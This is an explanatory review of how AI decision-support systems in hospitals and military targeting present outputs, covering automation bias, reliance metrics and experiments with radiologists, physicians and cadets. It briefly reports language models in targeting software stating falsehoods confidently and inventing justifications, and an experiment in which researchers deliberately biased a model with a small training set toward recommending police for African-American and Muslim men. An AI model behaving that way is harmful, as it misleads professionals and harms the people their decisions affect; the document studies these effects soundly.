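# How AI decision-support systems should present life-or-death information to the professionals who decide

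## What do these systems show, and what counts as good judgement with them?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an analysis, prediction, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these systems to read scans, catch dangerous prescriptions and estimate a patient's risk of dying. Armed forces use them to combine sensor data, find targets and compare plans of attack. They differ from decision-making systems such as autonomous weapons, whose software can both make a decision and use force to carry it out. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska made this distinction on a panel at a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023). With decision support, a trained professional (a clinician, analyst, operator or commander) decides whether and how to act on the output.

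How well that professional decides depends on the software's accuracy. It may also depend on how the software presents its output: as a number or a verdict, before or after the professional examines the case, one at a time or by the hundred.

### Two ordinary cases

Some decision-support software shows radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category beside a mammogram. BI-RADS is the standard scale for recording how suspicious a breast finding looks. Category 4 means suspicious and usually leads to a biopsy. The radiologist can study the image, compare it with last year's, and enter a different category. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists that Dratsch and colleagues based on this arrangement.

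A US targeting officer reviewing a site that software has nominated for attack may well be using the Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's flagship AI platform. Maven draws on many data feeds, including software that recognises targets automatically. Its main integrator is the data company Palantir, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available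 assets and gave a commander options.

The officer is less able than the radiologist to check the output. The radiologist has the primary evidence on the screen, while much of what the officer knows about the site may have come through the same platform that nominated it.

### What each kind of output leaves to the person

Software can hand over the same finding in several forms, and each form leaves a different share of the work undone.

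| Output | In the clinic | In targeting | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Chance of a heart attack in the coming years | Chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher | Decide how high is high enough to act |
| Label | "BI-RADS 4" | "Air-defence site" | Check the label against the evidence and decide what to do about it |
| Ranked list | Treatments for an irregular heartbeat, in order | Nominated sites, in order of priority | Choose, and think of what the list leaves out |
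| Alert | Warning that two drugs interact | Notice of a new radar emission | Judge whether the alert is true and urgent, and watch for everything that sets off no alert |
| Generated summary | Draft discharge report | Written account of the intelligence on a site | Find errors and omissions, which takes a return to the sources |
| Recommended action | One named antibiotic | A strike with a given aircraft and weapon | Accept or refuse, and work out the alternatives unaided |

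When a system shows a label instead of a score, the developer makes a value judgement that the professional would otherwise make. Suppose a model estimates an 8% chance of cancer. Whether that warrants a biopsy depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the same patient would not have a biopsy. A radiologist who sees "8%" can weigh these harms, but the label "suspicious" already depends on a threshold that the radiologist may not know.

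On the Hague panel, Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales made a related distinction between software that improves a user's picture of the situation and software that suggests what to do. He argued that people further along the chain can catch errors when software marks objects on satellite images, but have much less chance to do so when it selects actions. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO expected users to be more critical when shown the pros and cons of several actions than when shown only the most probable one. These were opinions from people who build and study such systems, and the panel offered no experiment to support them. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross added a limit that applies to every row of the table. Software that detects the shape of a tank provides a technical proxy, and a human still has to judge whether attacking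 that tank at that moment is lawful.

Generated summaries now appear alongside the older forms. Defense One (2026) explains that Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, is one component of Maven. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns commanders that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it. This makes checking harder, because a fluent paragraph gives few hints about which sentence is wrong.

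American medical regulation depends partly on the same differences. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device and so falls under its oversight. Under its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that offers a clinician a list of options, ranked or unranked, can stay outside the definition if it meets several other conditions. Software that issues one specific directive cannot, because the FDA does not regard a directive as support for the clinician's judgement. However, the agency does not intend to enforce this rule where only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific diagnostic output, but the 2026 version drops that statement, as the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes. Software that analyses a medical image, such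 as the radiologist's, remains a device whatever form its output takes.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The study of how people handle such outputs began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond, and half had only their instruments. The experimenters told the aided group that the instruments were always right but the aid was not always right. The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3% for the unaided students. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. In a related simulation, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, though they wrote afterwards that such a message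 alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The aid still helped on balance. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on this line of work, Skitka found that students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. The aided students got about six fewer right on the 12 events where the aid failed, but about eleven more right on the other 88.

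Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission), as the pilots did with the engine, or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission), as the students did. Both errors also occur in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants acted on false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions that the software did not flag.

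*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) further divides automation bias by what the person knew. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The distinction matters to designers because moving the evidence next to the output might help people who never looked at it, but would probably do little for those who looked and still deferred to the system.

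People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice although it is known to be more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the military example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

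Automation bias and algorithm aversion describe people's tendencies. To score decisions, researchers use terms for reliance. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, underreliance is rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A decision can count as overreliance even without automation bias, as when a radiologist studies a mammogram for ten minutes and still agrees with a wrong category.

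### The four outcomes

Crossing the system's correctness with the person's response gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Correct use | Underreliance |
| System wrong | Overreliance | Correct override |

In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers called it "automation bias" when participants followed the algorithm's wrong advice and "algorithm aversion" when they rejected its correct advice. These labels go slightly beyond what the experiment could observe. The researchers acknowledge this for aversion, since a cadet who keeps a first answer may distrust the algorithm or may simply feel sure.

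The grid should also include cases where the system raises no alert. If a system exists to raise alerts, raising none amounts to saying "nothing wrong here", so an error of omission belongs in the cell where the system is wrong and the person follows. The aircraft experiment could not capture such errors because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Two displays compared

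An invented example shows what the grid can and cannot settle. A professional faces 200 cases, each with two possible answers. The system is right in 180 of them, and the professional working alone is right in 160. Two displays present the same outputs in different ways, with these results:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| System right, person follows | 171 | 178 |
| System right, person overrides (underreliance) | 9 | 2 |
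| System wrong, person follows (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| System wrong, person overrides | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 181 | 182 |

The counts here represent exact long-run rates, since a gap of one case in a single trial would be noise. On the same 200 cases, display B yields more correct decisions than display A but also more overreliance, since the professional accepts 16 of the 20 wrong outputs under B and 10 under A. Both displays yield more correct decisions than the system or the professional alone, a result called complementarity. Which display is better therefore depends on whether the measure is joint accuracy or overreliance, and researchers have used both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies don't count overreliance and underreliance, and test only whether person and system together decide better than the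 person alone.

Another weakness of the overreliance count is that it includes mistakes the system did not cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. They argued that it can misname the cause of an error and so lead to remedies, usually training or new procedures, that leave other causes untouched. Suppose that the professional alone would have been right in 12 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong, and never changes an answer that the system agrees with. In the other 8 cases, the professional and the system make the same mistake independently. The output therefore drew the professional away from a right answer in only 2 of the 10 overreliance errors under display A, and in 8 of the errors under display B.

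Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their measure on cases of disagreement for a similar reason. When person and system give the same answer, nobody can tell which of them the final decision relied on. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the person goes with the system, given that the two disagree:

γ = Pr(final decision = system's answer | system's answer ≠ person's own answer)

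In the example's 44 disagreements, the system is right 32 times and the professional 12 times. The professional sides with the system 25 times (57%) under display A and 38 times (86%) under display B. An ideal judge who could tell in each case which was right would side with the system 32 times (73%) and finish with 192 correct decisions. By this measure, display A produces too little reliance overall, even though 10 of the errors under it are ordinarily counted as overreliance. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in the published literature. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people trusted it too little, but most of the measured loss came from people accepting its wrong advice.

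Their framework splits the shortfall into two parts. Someone who sided with the system in only 25 disagreements, but chose the best 25, would get 185 cases right, while display A's professional gets 181. So of the 11 decisions lost against the ideal, 7 come from relying on the system too rarely and 4 from relying on it in the wrong cases. For display B, 6 are lost from relying on it too often and 4 from relying on it in the wrong cases. A wrong overall level of trust may come from not knowing how accurate the system is, and showing its past accuracy could correct that. Relying on the system in the wrong cases calls for better information about each case, or a stronger push to think that case through.

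All this assumes that the evidence on the screen is good enough to settle each disagreement. If it were no help, the best policy would be to side with the system in all 44, since it is right in 32 of them, and even display B's 86% would be too low. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on what the professional can see on the display.

### What a mistake costs

So far every mistake has counted the same. Now suppose a mistake is fatal in the 20 cases the system gets wrong, but leads only to a repeat scan in the other 180. Display A then leads to 10 deaths and 9 repeat scans, and display B to 16 deaths and 2 repeat scans. Hardly anyone would choose B, because its one extra correct decision comes with six more deaths.

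The ranking of the displays reverses long before the stakes are that extreme. Suppose an underreliance error does 1 unit of harm and an overreliance error does x units. The total harm is 10x + 9 with display A and 16x + 2 with display B, so A is better once x exceeds 7/6, or once following a wrong output is more than about 17% worse than rejecting a right one. If the deadly cases are instead among the 180 where the output is right, B is much better, with 2 deaths against 9.

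A system's errors may sometimes be concentrated in the gravest cases. CSET notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and a rare tumour or a barracks that has become a clinic is both unfamiliar and dangerous to get wrong. But this overlap isn't guaranteed, so it has to be measured for each system and each use.

The cells of the grid also don't correspond to levels of harm. Overreliance includes both the radiologist who follows a false "benign" and leaves a cancer untreated and the one who follows a false "suspicious" and orders an unnecessary biopsy. A targeting officer who accepts a wrong nomination may kill civilians, but rejecting a right one may leave in place a launcher that kills other people. A tester who wants to weight the four outcomes by harm must first split them by the direction of the error.

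Reducing overreliance and making more decisions correct are therefore different goals, and nobody can say which of two displays is better without first stating how serious each kind of error is. Klonowska raised the military version of this problem at the Hague panel, asking what level of accuracy is sufficient and whether false positives are the same thing as collateral damage. According to Woodcock's summary, she said that designers will have to deal with these questions if they go unanswered.

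## How often do wrong AI outputs mislead doctors and soldiers?

Hospitals and armed forces rarely know how often a wrong output changes a decision. The truth about a case may emerge months later or never, and even then nobody can say what the professional would have decided without the system. Researchers therefore test how trained people respond to seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately mixed in with right ones. The results vary widely. Officer cadets gave up their first answer in about 8% of the trials where the advice was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists misjudged about 80% of the mammograms that carried a wrong suggestion. The range partly reflects differences in the people and tasks, but much of it comes from what each experiment counted and what it used as a comparison.

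### Radiologists

The 80% figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In their study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a BI-RADS category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers supplied the categories themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

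| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong.

The middle column covers radiologists who saw a correct suggestion, so the gap between the columns, 37 to 60 percentage points, combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% correctly, for example, then 40 points of their 60-point gap would be harm from wrong suggestions and 20 would be benefit from right ones.

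Two smaller studies compare participants' readings with AI to their own unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in a vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the artery wall. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable, but the drop among inexperienced readers is large.

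The other study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, looked at errors of omission. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, with the AI, they also fixed their eyes on these cancers less often and for less time.

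False marks did these readers little harm, and they still cleared healthy women at a good rate (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). That fits the aneurysm result for very experienced readers. This is probably because a mark shows the reader exactly where to look, so a veteran can dismiss a false one in seconds. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no particular spot to check and can guard against a miss only by searching the whole image as if the AI were not there.

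The study had few readers, and its test set deliberately included many AI mistakes. Still, the fall from 71% to 39% among professionals is the most worrying result in this group, because it is measured against the same readers' performance without AI.

### Physicians with a language model

A written diagnosis is harder to check than an AI's reading of an image, because a radiologist can look at the image again, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder case on 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output critically.

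Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

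The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points on the single most likely diagnosis.

These figures average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

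Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. In a later trial, the same group tested behavioural nudges, small prompts meant to steer people's choices, as a remedy (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

The gap in this trial may not be automation bias. People tend to make worse decisions when they receive wrong information from any source, and the trial doesn't show that the physicians deferred to ChatGPT *because* it was a machine. They might have done just as badly with a mistaken textbook or colleague.

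The objection is correct about the design, because both groups had advice from the same model and differed only in whether that advice contained errors. To test whether it matters that the advice came from a machine, a trial would have to give some physicians the same wrong recommendations and tell them that they came from a specialist or a reference book. If these physicians did just as badly, the problem would be wrong advice in general, but if they did better, the difference would be the effect of automation. A group with no advice would also help, because the current gap includes any benefit the second group missed by not getting good recommendations on three cases.

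In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who often read such images but have less training in it. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. For every participant, six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

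Both groups were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed an AI had produced it, but it still influenced their diagnoses.

Doctors differed widely in how they did on the two cases where they were given wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% got both cases wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Some of them would have erred without the advice, because a few of the X-rays were hard. Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the right answer depended on looking behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things.

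So the evidence favours the objection, though it doesn't settle the matter. Gaube and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels, but their margins of error are wide enough that one label could still have roughly doubled the odds of a right diagnosis. The label did matter in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an experiment that used the same materials but gave only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

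The experiment also used the same wording for advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human, so it tested the effect of AI's reputation but not of the way AI writes. A language model produces a long, fluent and confident case for its diagnosis, whereas a colleague might say "looks like a pneumothorax to me, but check the apex". To find out whether a model's wrong advice persuades physicians more than a colleague's, a trial would need to use advice that models and people had actually written.

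It hardly matters to the patient whether a doctor followed wrong advice because it came from a machine or because doctors readily take advice from any source. It matters somewhat to the hospital, because warnings about AI in particular will do little if the problem is a general readiness to take advice. Even if a wrong answer from AI does as much harm as one from a colleague, the total harm may differ. Physicians typically ask a colleague after taking a first look themselves, as Gaube and colleagues point out, while software can show an answer with every case from the start.

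### Friend or enemy aircraft

There is much less evidence from the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues describe their study of West Point cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study reuses a task from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

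The participant must say whether an aircraft belongs to their own country or an enemy. A guide shows how to tell from three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. The participant first does five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the real rounds, some of the features are partly or wholly hidden.

After answering, the participant sees a message that an AI algorithm or a human analyst has identified the aircraft as friendly or as an enemy. The message also states that this adviser either "has undergone extensive testing and training" or is still being tested and trained. The participant can then keep the first answer or change it. The advice is right or wrong at random, and a few rounds include no advice.

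The general public found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that switching depended on people's knowledge and experience of AI. In their statistical model, the chance of switching to agree with the AI was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

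The curve is weak support for that reading because it counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Somebody who is close to guessing also has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The curve shows how willing people were to take advice, but it is a poor measure of how often bad advice misled them. One of the paper's supplementary results comes closer to measuring that. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

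The experiment also included human advisers, so it is relevant to the objection about automation. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst. They switched more often for an AI than for a human when the adviser was still in training, but they showed no general preference for the AI.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets and compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the visible features. The same errors appear as two quite different percentages, so the counts are easy to misread.

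| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| The same, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| The same, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% and 18.2% are the better measure of how often wrong advice misled these people, because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. The higher figures come from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background in and attitudes to AI. The adjustment changes very little, since dividing the 20 and the 143 by half the number of rounds gives 7.8% and 18.0%.

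Even those two percentages understate how susceptible people were to wrong advice. With only two possible answers, wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right, because it agreed with everyone else. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice changed roughly 10% of the cadets' right answers and roughly 35% of the public's. These are rough estimates, since the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published percentages imply.

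The last two rows of the table have a more serious problem, which is that the counts cannot support the two conclusions Kahn and colleagues reach. They call the cases in these rows algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice and that cadets were no better than the public in this respect.

The AI's advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. A cadet could reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, which at 77% accuracy would happen in about 60 rounds. The paper records 229 rejections, so most of these must be cadets who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed, and reasonably kept their answer. The public's 718 "rejections" in about 796 rounds have the same explanation, since even people who guess are wrong only half the time.

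The paper's coding rule explains this. It counts people as following the advice only if they *switched* to match it, so a person who agreed from the start counts as not following. The totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so these counts cannot have been limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, although the paper mentions selecting such rounds. The near-identical 44% and 45% result mostly from the study's design. Half of the advice was right and few people switched, so any group's figure would be a little below 50%. How often cadets actually refuse a correct identification remains unknown.

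The finding on wrong advice is better supported, and it casts doubt on an assumption behind the original survey. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. But the cadets did the task much better and were misled much less often. It is less clear why. Their military and AI instruction may explain the difference, but they were also all volunteers from a single American academy, and they took the test three years after the comparison group, which came from nine countries.

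Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as "extensively tested" as for one described as still in training, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the laboratory, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because both advisers were wrong equally often.

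### Error rates and stakes

None of these percentages measures how often AI misleads professionals at work. That rate is the chance that the system is wrong multiplied by the chance that a wrong output turns a right decision into a wrong one. Experiments set the first chance artificially high to produce enough errors to study. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in a quarter of the chest X-rays, and in about half of the aircraft rounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography rate as far above that of systems in clinical use.

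Suppose wrong suggestions mislead a radiologist half the time. A system that is wrong in 30% of cases would then cause 15 wrong decisions in every 100, and a system that is wrong in 2% of cases would cause one.

But the share of wrong suggestions that people accept may not stay at one half. People who meet an error every few cases have a chance to become suspicious, while people who meet one a month may stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the radiologist now accepts 80% of the rare wrong suggestions, the system misleads them in 1.6 of every 100 decisions. That is still far less harm than the 15 in 100 from the less accurate system. But the experiments, which use inflated error rates, could underestimate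 how likely a professional is to accept an error when errors are rare.

Some systems in use are also worse than anything in these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

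The studies also lacked real consequences. No patient's treatment depended on the planted errors, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Such caution protects against wrong outputs, but it can also lead people to reject correct ones. The crew of the USS Vincennes, despite the high stakes, overrode a system that Kahn and colleagues say was right.

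## Should the system recommend, and should it speak before or after the person?

In most of the experiments described so far, software gave people a verdict and the researchers varied whether it was right. A designer can vary what the software shows. It can give an instruction ("call the police"), a description ("signs of violence risk"), the evidence for and against each option, or a critique of a plan the professional has already made. The designer can separately choose whether the output appears before the professional looks at the case, while they work on it, after they have committed to an answer, or only when they ask. For example, a hospital could require radiologists to record their own category before the software shows either a rival category or a list of suspicious features.

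### Instructions and descriptions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared instructions with descriptions in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Each summary described the man as white or African-American, chosen at random, and some mentioned that he was Muslim.

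One group decided without AI. The other four saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately biased to suggest police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Creating the bias took only 2,000 short training sentences. For some participants the output was worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and for others as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

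The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no effect. If clinicians called the police for 30 of 100 white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40 of 100 African-American men.

| Advice | Man is African-American | Man is Muslim | Model favours police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
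| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no detectable bias when they decided alone or saw the biased model's flags, but they became biased when they saw its instructions. Non-experts showed the same pattern. With 79 to 102 clinicians in each group, chance could explain the difference between 1.54 and 1.12, but it could hardly explain the difference between 2.82 and 0.87 in the last column. The firmest finding is therefore that clinicians followed the biased model's instructions and disregarded its flags.

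Flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased (1.57 against 2.74). The experiment measured only unequal treatment and had no right answers, so we can't tell from it whether weaker influence would improve decisions overall. The two formats also differed in more than wording, because people in the instruction groups saw a recommendation on every call, while those in the flag groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help.

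Still, a description plausibly leaves more of a person's judgement intact than an instruction does. The clinician has to judge how likely violence is, and then whether that likelihood justifies sending the police. An instruction covers both judgements, but a clinician who sees only a flag still has to make the second, and will probably go back to the call summary to do so. A flag is also easier to check, because the clinician can look for signs of violence in the summary. Adam and colleagues also suggest that clinicians disregarded the biased flags in particular because the biased model's advice favoured the police so often that it may have seemed unreasonable.

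However, less directive advice does not always lead to better decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every combination beforehand. Each physician saw one of three kinds of AI advice, and decided one case without any.

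| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from no advice, but showing a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than listing options to avoid. This is surprising because the recommendations were poor. Physicians often improved on them by choosing a treatment one step away, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs. Poor lists of options to avoid were also harmful, because they reduced the share of physicians choosing a listed treatment from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though some of the listed treatments were good.

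Sivaraman and colleagues think a single conflicting recommendation made physicians reassess the patient, while several options drew their attention to the software. The direct evidence is thin. Seven participants wrote that the AI made them think harder, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

The number of possible actions may help explain why the two experiments had different results. A clinician choosing between police and medical help can only follow an instruction or refuse it, but a physician choosing a treatment can start from a recommendation and revise it. Instructions are therefore probably most dangerous in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon.

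### Evidence for and against

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that software should often give no recommendation. Miller objects that most systems recommend an answer and then justify it, so a person who doubts the answer gets no help weighing the alternatives. Adding written reasons or a heatmap doesn't solve this if they support only the recommended answer.

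In Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, the professional chooses a hypothesis and the software shows the evidence for and against it. He illustrates it with a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely, and the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The display lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change). The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way.

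Miller argues that this fits how experts think. They use intuition to find a few likely answers, then test them. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

One way to calculate such evidence is to compare how often a finding occurs when the hypothesis is true and when it is false:

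weight of evidence = log [ Pr(finding | hypothesis true) / Pr(finding | hypothesis false) ]

Suppose 20% of melanomas itch, but only 10% of other lesions do. The ratio is 2, so its logarithm is positive and itching counts in favour of melanoma. If only 5% of melanomas itched, the ratio would be one half, and itching would count against melanoma by the same amount.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system based on this measure. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than those who saw recommendations, but they were slightly more likely to rely on it too little. The weights come from a model, so if the model has learned a false pattern, the evidence will be wrong too, no matter how it is displayed. Users can also often work out which answer the system would have recommended by adding up the weights.

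Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, studied software that underlined sentences in a child's records that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged four real cases, two with the software. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when its suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was incorrect.

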